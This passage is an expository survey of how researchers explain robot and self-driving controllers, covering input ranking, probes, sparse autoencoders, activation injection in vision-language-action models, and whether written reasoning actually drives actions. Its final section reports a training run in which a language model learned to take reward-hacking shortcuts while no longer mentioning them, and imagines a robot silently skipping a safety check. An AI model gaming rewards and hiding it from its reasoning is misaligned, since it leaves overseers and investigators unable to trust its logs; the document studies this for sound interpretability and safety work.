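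They also checked the scores by replacing the highest-ranked inputs and rerunning the tasks. On a measure of how much success the robot lost, their ranking reached 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking based on immediate changes in movement and 0.28 for a random one. The robot rarely succeeded with only the highest-ranked inputs, whichever method ranked them, so the scores were more useful for finding inputs the robot needed than for finding a set that was enough for it to succeed.

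The importance of a later input also depended on what had happened earlier. Among pairs of inputs that seemed able to substitute for each other, the later one raised the success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was intact and 8.2 points when it was missing. This resembles the braking controller, except that the inputs here partly replace each other instead of reinforcing each other.

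Rerunning whole tasks also has limits. Kim and Park tested one controller in simulation and started from successful runs, while engineers and investigators usually want to explain failures. A score based on success also cannot explain every choice, such as why the arm went left round a cup when going right would have worked as well. After a real crash, an investigator cannot rerun the journey from the log alone, because a car that behaved differently would soon need pictures that the log does not contain.

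## Changing a neural controller's activations to find out why it acts

Scoring a robot's inputs can show that a coat in the picture or a word in the instruction affected its movement, but not what the network did with that information. To find out, researchers study the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes. They can also change these numbers while the robot runs and see how its behaviour changes.

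### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of this research uses VLAs, and much of it uses π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. As Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain, π0.5 has two main parts. Its backbone is a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its action expert is a smaller network, with 300 million parameters, that plans the movement. The model works in four steps:

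1. It splits the camera images into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. Each piece becomes a token, which the network represents as a list of numbers.
2. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens and then processes every token separately. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations.
3. The action expert adds tokens of its own, one for each of the next 50 actions. Its 18 layers take in information from the backbone, so the plan can depend on the images and the instruction.
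4. The expert turns random noise into a plan. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.

The last step uses a technique called flow matching. In training, the network receives mixtures of noise x₀ and a correct action x₁,

x<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

and learns to output the difference x₁ − x₀, known as the velocity. When the robot runs, the program starts from fresh noise and adds a tenth of the network's velocity ten times. If one of the seven numbers starts at 1 and should end at 4, the velocity is 3, and

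1 + 10 × (3 ÷ 10) = 4

OpenVLA, an older model, has no action expert. It outputs each action as seven tokens, selecting each from 256 possible values, much as a language model selects its next word. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous values instead.

### Linear probes

A probe is a simple formula that estimates something about the robot from its activations:

estimate = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that an engineer fits to recorded rollouts, for example to predict the distance between the gripper and a bowl. If the formula also predicts the distance accurately on new rollouts, the activations contain that distance in an easily readable form.

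In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used a probe on π0.5's activations to identify, with 99.3% accuracy, the type of instruction the robot had received. On another model, GR00T N1.5, probes predicted with 96.4% accuracy whether a rollout would succeed. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) builds a monitor from probes fitted to successful demonstrations. The monitor estimates how far a task has progressed and raises an alarm if a robot's progress departs from the usual pattern.

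However, a probe can find information that the controller does not use. Grant and colleagues identified the 20 numbers, out of 1,024 in one layer of π0.5, that best distinguished between tasks, and replaced them with values from a different task. This did not switch the robot to the other task. It still completed its current task every time in three of the five pairs of tasks they tried, and 67% of the time in a fourth.

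### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the engineer thought to look for. It is also hard to interpret activations one number at a time, because each number usually contributes to many concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

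z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Training adjusts W and b to make the rebuilt activations ĥ as close as possible to the originals h. TopK keeps the largest features and sets the rest to zero. Grant and colleagues turned 1,024 activations into up to 8,192 features, of which only 64 could be active at once.

The features come without names, so researchers usually look at the moments when a feature is active and guess what those moments have in common, such as the gripper being near a bowl. They can test the guess by changing the feature while the robot runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) fixed single features of OpenVLA at high values. For 12 of 14 features named after a movement, the share of steps in which the robot moved that way rose from 0–25% to 92–100%.

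### Injecting one task into another

In activation injection, researchers replace a network's activations with ones recorded earlier. Grant and colleagues used this method to test whether robots follow their instructions or replay movements tied to fixed coordinates. They studied six controllers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, in over 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated.

Suppose a robot has put a bowl on a stove, and the researchers have recorded its activations at every step. They then give it another task, such as opening a drawer, with a new instruction. At each step t, they replace the activations of layer ℓ with the recorded ones:

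h<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>current</sup>(t) ← h<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>recorded</sup>(t)

If the recorded activations represent a goal, such as picking up the bowl, the robot should find the bowl wherever it is now. If they represent a movement tied to coordinates, the robot should reach for where the bowl used to be.

To score a rollout, the researchers compared the robot's movements with those of a normal rollout of each task:

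Δ = cos(movement, recorded task) − cos(movement, current task)

The cosine is 1 when two movements point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. A positive Δ means that the injected task won. The main scoring rule leaves out near-ties, in which Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The table gives the share of rollouts that the injected task won:

| Controller | Main figure | With near-ties counted |
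|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

A near-tie can mean that the two tasks call for similar movements, which is a reason to exclude it, or that the robot followed neither task, in which case excluding it makes injection look more effective than it was. Excluding near-ties made no difference on π0.5, where they were very rare. It made a very large difference on X-VLA, although another measure, based on the velocity of the hand, gives 52.8% with near-ties counted.

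Near-ties cannot explain the gap for GR00T N1.5. The lower figure comes from 180 rollouts, of which the injected task won 12 and about 10 were near-ties. Leaving those out would raise the figure only to

12 ÷ 170 = 7.1%

so most of the difference must come from the choice of rollouts or the way of measuring movement. The 57.0% is therefore weak evidence.

SmolVLA's 52.1% is close to what a random disturbance would produce. When Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, the robot was counted as following the injected task in 50% of 50 rollouts, and in 45.5% of 200 in a repeat, because it moved aimlessly and its movements resembled either task about equally often. On Meta-World, another set of tasks, SmolVLA followed the injected task only 12.4% of the time. The sixth controller, ACT, did not respond to injection at the place tested.

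Only π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT followed the injected task in a clear majority of rollouts on both counts. When the researchers compared the whole path of π0.5's hand instead of its direction at each step, the injected task's share fell from 98.5% to 87.0% in a sample of 338 rollouts. When they injected recorded activations in shuffled order, the robot still followed the injected task in 87.0% of 54 rollouts. A robot that performs a task's steps in random order is unlikely to complete it, so the score mostly reflects the general direction of movement rather than whether the robot performs the task.

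### Why the arm closed on empty air

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm, a UR10e. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and without injection it completed 160 of 210 attempts. They then moved an object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and injected the recorded activations. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

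This looks like striking evidence that π0.5 stores movements as coordinates. But the researchers had injected at layers 16 and 17, and since the numbering starts at 0, these are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. After them, the network only converts the activations into a velocity. Whatever the cameras showed, the network would output the recorded velocities, and the plan would come out as

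new plan = recorded plan + (new noise − recorded noise)

In the earlier example, the recorded velocity was 3, so if the new noise starts at 1.5 instead of 1, the result is 4.5 instead of 4. The paper's simulations confirm this, as the robot's action matched the recorded one exactly when the original noise was used. On the physical arm, the researchers always reused the original noise because the injection worked poorly without it.

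The arm was therefore replaying recorded commands, and it would have missed a moved object even if π0.5 normally tracked objects perfectly. A run without injection is better evidence of the controller's own behaviour. Without injection, π0.5 reached the moved object when given the recorded task's instruction, so Grant and colleagues attribute the fixed coordinates to the injected activations.

The same problem affects some of their other tests. π0.5 followed the injected task in every rollout even when they had trained it on a tenth of the usual data, but replaying the last layers should work on almost any controller. When they blended recorded and live activations, 4 of 35 rollouts followed the injected task with a quarter recorded, and 34 did with half recorded. Blending at the last layers is probably close to averaging two sets of commands, so it reveals little about how the network chose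 either set. The random-number control rules out the possibility that any disturbance would trigger the recorded task, but it does not rule out replay.

Tests without injection provide better evidence for fixed coordinates. When other researchers moved the objects in simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate dropped from 92–98% to 8–38%. The controller may have memorised positions, or it may have trouble recognising objects in unfamiliar places. Another team blames changes in how the trained network processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that probes can still read the relevant information from the activations with over 99% accuracy. But the action expert may not use all the information that a probe can read.

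### Injecting at earlier layers

An earlier injection would be a fairer test if the remaining layers could still respond to the live images. On OpenVLA-OFT, Grant and colleagues injected once at each of five layers, from the first to the last, and once at all layers together. At most a third of the 1,079 rollouts therefore replaced the last layer. With near-ties counted, the injected task won about 841 rollouts. Even if it won all 360 that replaced the last layer, it must also have won at least

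841 − 360 = 481

of the other 719, or 67%. So the effect was not confined to the end of the network. But OpenVLA-OFT handles images, words and actions in a single stack, and replacing the whole output of an early layer may also remove the live images from everything that follows. Injecting into an early layer of π0.5's action expert would avoid this, because its later layers still receive information from the backbone.

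A different experiment by the same team is more convincing. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, so the robot no longer had a task. They then calculated how the true instruction would have changed the activations in an early layer of the backbone, and added that difference:

h ← h + (average h with the instruction − average h with filler)

The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task:

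| Controller | True instruction | Filler | Filler plus difference | Filler plus random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 8% | 75% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91% | 3% | 93% | 10% |
| X-VLA | 96% | 2% | 56% | 3% |
| SmolVLA | 92% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

The edit specifies no movement, and on π0.5 it was enough to add a single direction to the instruction's tokens and those after them. The robot still had to find the object and plan how to reach it, so a replay cannot explain the success. This is good evidence that, in four of the five controllers, part of the activations represents which task to do. But the researchers calculated each edit from rollouts in the same scene and did not test whether it could override a competing instruction.

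### An accurate autoencoder that stopped the robot working

Sparse autoencoders can mislead researchers even when they rebuild activations accurately. Averaging the activations of π0.5's 50 action tokens before passing them to the autoencoder saves computation. But when Grant and colleagues did this and replaced all 50 tokens' activations with the rebuilt average, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. When the autoencoder processed each token separately, the rate was 81.3%.

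The averaged version captured over 95% of the variation in its reconstruction, but it only had to reconstruct the average, which leaves out how one action differs from the next. Suppose the hand should move 4 cm to the right and then 4 cm to the left. The average movement is zero, and an autoencoder could reproduce it perfectly while the robot did not move.

This warning applies more to some controllers than to others. Averaging also cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, but it made little difference to SmolVLA or to the part of GR00T N1.5 that plans actions. X-VLA did better with averaging (80.4%) than without it (50.6%). Most of the damage disappears if researchers keep the original activations and add only the change they want to make. In single comparisons, this raised success from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. There is no such result for π0.5.

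Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found a similar mismatch without any averaging. On the original OpenVLA, an autoencoder in a middle layer captured 99.9% of the variation, yet the robot completed none of its tasks. They suggest that small errors make the model pick the wrong one of its 256 possible values, and that these errors build up over the seven tokens of an action. The robot then tends to stop, and it stays stopped because the picture no longer changes. On π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, success stayed at 95% or higher with their autoencoders.

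Before interpreting an autoencoder's features, an engineer should run the robot on the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds. If the robot can no longer do its task, the autoencoder has lost information that the controller uses.

### Neurons linked to words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did not need an autoencoder. Because a VLA grows out of a language model, its layers still contain neurons that favour particular words. Part of each layer's output is a weighted sum

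output = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x) × w<sub>i</sub>

where f<sub>i</sub>(x) is how active neuron i is and w<sub>i</sub> is a fixed list of numbers. The researchers converted each w<sub>i</sub> into the words it makes most likely. For one neuron these were "fast", "FAST" and "quickly". They then set a group of such neurons to a fixed high value while the robot worked.

In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved on average 28% further when the activations of "fast" neurons were raised than when those of "slow" neurons were. On a physical UR5 arm running a related model, π0-FAST, raising the activations of "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower. Raising those of "high" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm already lifted the toy high. Raising those of random neurons also had little effect, which suggests the link between the "low" neurons and the lower path was real.

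The evidence for speed on the physical arm is more limited. The researchers calculated the steered movements but executed only the normal ones, so that they could compare all versions in the same situations. The movements planned with "slow" neurons were the shortest, and those planned with "fast" neurons resembled the normal ones. The researchers did not observe the arm itself slowing down, and a slower movement might have changed the later images and therefore the later plan.

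An engineer could use this method to test whether neurons linked to caution made a robot move slowly. She would have to lower their activations in the situation where the robot was slow and see whether it sped up. Häon and colleagues mostly raised activations, which shows what effects those neurons can have but not whether they caused the robot's usual behaviour. The words linked to neurons can also be misleading. The "slow" group on the real arm included neurons for "safe", and Häon and colleagues warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

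### Features tied to events in the movement

Actions are harder to label than words, so Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movements. Their program finds the points where the hand's path changes, then groups similar moments from different rollouts by image, robot position and progress through the task. One group might contain all the moments when the gripper closes on a bowl. The program then looks for features that switch on briefly at that event, or that switch on or off and stay that way.

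To test the chosen features, the researchers set each one to zero and ran the robot. On OpenVLA, removing features tied to events reduced average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing the features that were most active throughout the task reduced it only to 63.5%, and removing random ones did not reduce it. Timing therefore helped the researchers find features that affected success.

Removing features from π0.5 did not help explain its actions. In the backbone, removing any single feature barely affected success. In the action expert, removing either event-related features or generally active ones usually cut success to almost zero, while removing random ones did much less harm. When removing a feature stops the robot from doing anything useful, the result reveals little about that feature's particular role. In a further test, removing features chosen for one task harmed other tasks almost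 as much, so those features probably support movement in general.

Smaller edits were more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature by half, the simulated robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and amplifying a different feature raised it by 7.2 cm on another task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. However, the researchers had picked the first feature at random, so their ranking by events had not identified it. On a physical arm that had to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the last layer left the hand further from the correct chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached. They say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

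### Which parts of an instruction matter

The first version of the paper by Grant and colleagues, from March 2026, suggested that π0.5 hardly needed its instruction. On simulated tasks that shared one scene, its success rate was 83.3% with the correct instruction and 80.0% with an empty one. The current version reports that an empty instruction reduces success on those tasks to 5.8%, in 500 rollouts. This is more consistent with the results for the other controllers. X-VLA's success rate, for example, dropped from 98.8% to 10% when several tasks were possible in the same scene, but only to 60% when the objects made the intended task easier to infer.

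Wulff and Cangelosi published their study in October 2026 and compared it with the March version. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways, from using a synonym to deleting it entirely. They ran π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7 on the altered instruction, restored one layer's activations to their values under the original instruction, and measured how much this changed the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. This form of activation injection is usually called activation patching.

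Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" in place of "left", but much less to the name of an object that was not in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a harmless synonym. Grant and colleagues similarly found that changing an object's name in π0.5's instruction made no statistically significant difference to where the hand ended up, although replacing the whole instruction with another task's cut success from 91.5% to 0%. These controllers therefore use language but may make little use of the object's name. An engineer whose robot picked up the wrong object would have reason to test first whether changing the name affects what the robot does.

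Wulff and Cangelosi say their results confirm that trained VLAs rely almost entirely on vision, but their evidence from empty and reversed instructions fits the later figures better. They measured error against the original demonstration and did not let a robot act on the altered instructions. Their results therefore show that a word affected the movement, but not that the model used it correctly, for example by sending the robot to the right-hand plate when the instruction said "right".

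They also tested attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effects of many injections at once. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects on GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 on π0.5, where an engineer relying on the shortcut could have examined the wrong layers.

All four studies found that changing activations can alter a robot's behaviour. Three also tried random changes for comparison, and these mostly had weaker or less specific effects. The studies also found that methods do not transfer reliably between controllers. For example, averaging tokens helps X-VLA but ruins π0.5, and timing can be used to identify important features on OpenVLA but not in π0.5's action expert. An engineer would need to repeat the checks on her own robot, even if it ran a newer version of the same model.

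### Diagnosing real failures

None of the four studies traced a failure to a previously unknown cause and then confirmed the cause by correcting the robot. Häon and colleagues changed how a working robot moved, Jin and colleagues mainly made working robots fail, and Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts.

Grant and colleagues offer rules for diagnosis. Injecting the wrong activations into π0.5's action expert made the robot go to the wrong place without hesitating, while injecting them into the backbone made it stall. They suggest that an engineer who sees either behaviour should suspect the corresponding part. But they derived these rules from faults they had caused themselves, and a robot may stall for many other reasons, such as a worn gripper or a blocked camera.

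Grant and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody had deliberately caused. In one simulated task, π0.5 failed from 25 consecutive starting arrangements of the objects, though it succeeded from 43 of the 50 on either side. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed from all 25, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23, so the arrangements were not impossible. Grant and colleagues attribute the failures to reliance on fixed coordinates. Counting successes is enough to find this pattern, and they do not report an edit to the activations that made π0.5 succeed.

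Ahmed and colleagues come closer to a diagnosis with MIND, a system they tested on three VLAs in simulation and on a physical robot. MIND learns from recorded successes and failures how named features normally behave. When the features depart from that pattern, it raises an alarm and reports which ones contributed most. For example, if the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the robot decided to close too early.

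On π0.5, the named features separated failures from successes about as well as the full activations did, with scores of 0.991 and 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and gave half as many false alarms. An accurate alarm does not prove that the explanation is right, because the features that best reveal a failure may be reacting to it rather than causing it. The names also come from a list that the researchers wrote in advance, so MIND cannot name a cause that is missing from the list.

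An engineer could test MIND's explanation by suppressing the closing feature until the gripper is near the bowl. If the robot then picked up the bowl, and suppressing an unrelated feature did not help, she would have good evidence that closing too early caused the failure.

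## Robots that write out their reasoning before they act

Before each movement, some VLAs write a few lines of text about the task, the next step and the objects in view. Researchers call this text chain-of-thought, or simply reasoning. It is much easier to read than the features inside a network, which take many recorded rollouts and some guesswork to interpret.

The robot's written reasoning resembles a log of reasons, and a manufacturer could copy it straight into the field where an ethical black box records the reason for a decision. HEXAR uses language models to explain a log after the robot has acted, but this text exists before the robot moves, so it may help cause the movement or may have no effect on it.

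### A mushroom and a white cup

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write about 350 tokens before it acts, where the original model outputs only the seven tokens of the action. This is what their controller wrote while the robot arm was holding a mushroom, with the longer lines shortened or summarised:

| Part | Text |
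|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| Plan | Four steps, from reaching the mushroom to leaving it in the cup |
| Reason for the step | The mushroom is picked up |
| Step | Move to the cup |
| Reason for the movement | The cup is positioned below the arm |
| Movement | Move down |
| Gripper and objects | Pixel positions of the gripper, the cup and the table |

The robot acts next, and an action that matched this text would lower the hand. But the user objected that the cup was in front of the gripper, not below it. If the text is faithful, an engineer can see at once that the robot misjudged the cup's position.

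The reasoning also made the robot more capable. It completed 66% of tasks with a familiar camera angle and 64% with an unfamiliar one. OpenVLA, trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning, completed 44% and 30%. In one failure, the text labelled a hammer as a screwdriver, and the arm reached for the hammer instead of a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues found that text and actions often matched, but they caution that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

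The origin of the training texts is another reason for caution. In the original demonstrations, people steered the arm by remote control, and nobody recorded their reasons. The researchers therefore gave a language model, Gemini 1.0, the instruction, a description of the scene and the list of movements, and had it write a justification for each movement. This means the robot learned from plausible reasons written afterwards by another model. To save time, the robot also kept parts of its own text for five steps before updating them, so a logged reason could be slightly out of date.

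### Gemini Robotics and Alpamayo

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics line includes "embodied reasoning" (ER) models, which plan, and VLAs, which move the robot. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presents a planning model that can also read pressure gauges. DeepMind, quoted by Human Progress, describes it as a robot's high-level reasoning model, which can call a VLA as a tool. Its successor, announced in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), can follow video and coordinate several robots. The newest VLA is version 2.5, from November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) emphasises its dexterity, reliability and safety.

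When an ER model calls a VLA, the module that moves the robot, it sends a request that an engineer can log to see what the VLA had to do. The request alone does not show why the ER model chose that step or how the VLA decided on its movements. It is unclear what reasoning, if any, version 2.5 itself writes before it moves.

NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo, writes a short rationale, such as an intention to yield to a cyclist, and plans a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA built a set of driving examples with written reasoning, then trained the model in stages. The last stage improved the model's reasoning and the match between its reasoning and its output. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the part of the model that plans the path receives the text as an input. The text can therefore affect where the car goes, but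 the planner does not necessarily follow it.

### Why agreement is not enough

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe controllers of this kind with the formula

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The network first writes the text z from the robot's observation o, then chooses the action a from both z and o. It could therefore ignore the text and choose the action from the observation alone.

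If the delivery robot in the doorway had such a controller, its text might read "Person ahead, stop". An engineer could combine two pictures with two texts:

| Picture | Text | Result if only the text matters | Result if only the picture matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat on the door | "Person ahead, stop" | Stops | Stops |
| Coat on the door | "Doorway clear, drive on" | Drives | Stops |
| No coat | "Person ahead, stop" | Stops | Drives |
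| No coat | "Doorway clear, drive on" | Drives | Drives |

In normal use, the robot would write "person" when it saw the coat and "clear" when it didn't, so only the top and bottom rows would occur. The text and the action would always agree, whether or not the text influenced the action. To find out whether it does, the engineer has to create one of the middle rows by editing the text.

Foutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a controller faithful if the observation can affect the action only through the text. A faithful controller's text and actions are always consistent, but consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. Their definition is stricter than an engineer needs. The words "turn right" do not specify a steering angle, so a car has to get the exact curve from its cameras, which the definition rules out. For an engineer, it would be enough if changing the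 text from "turn right" to "keep lane" kept the car in its lane.

Disagreement between the text and the action is easier to interpret than agreement. If the text reads "slow down" and the car speeds up, the text does not explain what the car did.

### Editing what the robot has written

Zawalski and colleagues corrected their physical robot arm by editing its written reasoning. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a comment such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match the comment. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Controllers without written reasoning improved less when ChatGPT worked the same kind of comment into their instructions.

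Trinh and colleagues ran a more controlled test in simulation, on a VLA called DeepThinkVLA. It writes new text before every ten actions. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They used ten tasks that share one scene, which meant that the picture could not reveal which task to do. The table shows how often the robot completed the original task in 600 attempts per row:

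| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning recovered

(59.3 − 11.5) ÷ (97.3 − 11.5) = 56%

of the lost success, and it helped on all ten tasks. The researchers took this reasoning from the same model, which they had run separately on the correct instruction, so only the text could have carried the right goal to the robot. This is strong evidence that the text influenced the movement. As with activation injection, the researchers replaced something inside the controller while it ran, but here people can read what they replaced.

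The reasoning had only a partial influence. Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. The wrong instruction probably still affected the robot directly, and the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning may also have hurt performance. The researchers did not test a wrong instruction with no reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from removing the wrong reasoning rather than adding correct reasoning.

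The second row of the table matters most to somebody reading a log, because it shows that the robot completed the correct task in about three quarters of attempts even though its reasoning named the wrong objects throughout. An investigator who took the text as the reason for those movements would have been wrong. The result may exaggerate the robot's independence from its text, though, because most of the substitute names referred to objects that were not in the scene, so the robot could not have acted on them. Trinh and colleagues watched recordings of five attempts at one task with wrong reasoning, and saw the robot succeed in three and go for the object named in the text in the other two.

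The same controller's text can also matter more in some situations than in others. In an earlier round of tests, wrong reasoning reduced success by 19.3 points on these ten tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the form of the task revealed more of the goal. An engineer who confirmed that the text mattered in one setting would have to test it again in another.

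Some parts of the written reasoning may also affect the robot's actions more than others. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises a finding by Trinh's team that DeepThinkVLA's actions depended on the objects named in its reasoning but not on the order of the steps or on position words. The two VLAs that Wulff and Cangelosi studied responded to their instructions in nearly the opposite way. Trinh and colleagues also cite a test that paired GraspVLA's reasoning for one task with an instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

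### What a car writes and where it goes

Foutter and colleagues compared text and movement in driving models without editing the text. They began with 200 driving scenes and two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator judged whether each version's text fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even when its text was no better or was worse. This suggests that text and path are only loosely connected, but the results were mixed, and observation alone cannot show what caused the path.

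They then used an image generator to add hazards to 66 real scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It responded in both, with the text and path consistent, in only 4.6%. In one scene with a cyclist, it wrote that it would yield but planned a path that steered without slowing down. An investigator who had only the text might have wrongly blamed the brakes for the failure to slow down. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's planner acted on the predicted paths in the log.

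The 4.6% appears to represent three scenes out of 65. If text and path had responded independently, both would have responded in about

65 × 0.169 × 0.154 = 1.7 scenes

by chance. The difference between 1.7 and 3 is too small to show that the text influenced the path. None of the models had trained on generated images, so the low scores also say little about how well Alpamayo drives on real roads.

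Foutter and colleagues changed the picture, which tests whether the text and the path respond to the same hazard. They call this a direct test of causality, but a new picture can change the text and the path separately. To test whether the text affects the path, they would have had to keep the picture the same and change "yield" to "continue" in the text.

They also trained a driving model to be more consistent. A second network, called Pinocchio, checked five links: whether the description fitted the picture, whether the justification followed from the description, whether the manoeuvre followed from the justification, and whether the path fitted both the manoeuvre and the justification. The driving model earned a reward when these links held and when its path was close to a human driver's. On about 20,000 scenes in Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for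 a model rewarded only for its path. The model trained for consistency had a path error about 4% larger.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged these scenes and had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates well. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. On the scenes with added hazards, the new model scored 7.6% (five scenes, against three for Alpamayo), which Foutter and colleagues describe as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result.

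*Do What You Say* (2025) presents a method that also enforces consistency between text and movement while the robot runs. It checks whether a planned movement would have the outcome described in the text, and steers the robot accordingly. If a program rejects movements that do not match the text, the text helps determine what the robot does, but it still may not reveal why the network wrote that plan.

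### Reasoning that helps without being written

A robot that performs better after learning to write its reasoning might seem to be using what it writes. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested this by training controllers on reasoning and then having them act without writing any. One method, called dropout, left the reasoning out of some training examples. Another, pre-training, taught the model to write reasoning first and to move the robot afterwards. The table shows success rates over 13,500 simulated attempts and 111 real ones per controller:

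| Training | Writes text when it acts? | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning, with dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning, as pre-training | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning throughout | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, the controller trained with dropout did nearly as well as the one that wrote out its reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network learned during training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the network could absorb the reasoning and no longer needed to write it out. On the more varied real tasks, the controller that wrote out its reasoning did best, while the dropout controller, without the text, more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle.

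Extra computing time does not seem to explain the benefit. Simulated controllers trained with meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning succeeded about 64% of the time, less often than the controller with no reasoning.

These results mean that better performance is not evidence of a faithful explanation, though a robot might still use its text when it writes one and manage without it otherwise. Chen and colleagues also show examples in which the robot succeeded even though its text contained mistakes or invented details, so those details probably did not control the movement.

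Writing out reasoning slows a robot down, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to leave it out. The controller that wrote its reasoning could make about one decision a second, even on a faster processor, while the others made more than three. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that training on valid reasoning helps a robot that doesn't write any when it acts. It also reports that shorter, more selective reasoning made a real robot arm faster and more successful.

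A robot that acts without first writing out its reasoning leaves no written reasons in the log. If its controller was trained with dropout, an engineer could feed it the recorded images after an accident and switch its reasoning on. But the robot would not have written that text when it acted, so the text would be a post-hoc explanation and would need the same checks as any other.

### Penalising what a model writes

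Training can also make written reasoning less informative, though the evidence comes from a language model, not a robot. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

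Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, so someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed more of them.

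In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, although Google compared only two runs.

The same thing could happen to a robot that plans with a language model or uses a VLA that writes out its reasoning. A warehouse robot might learn to save time by skipping a second check for people in an aisle. If its training penalised the sentence "skip the second check", the robot might stop writing it but still skip the check. Its log would look better but would lack the entry most useful to an investigator.

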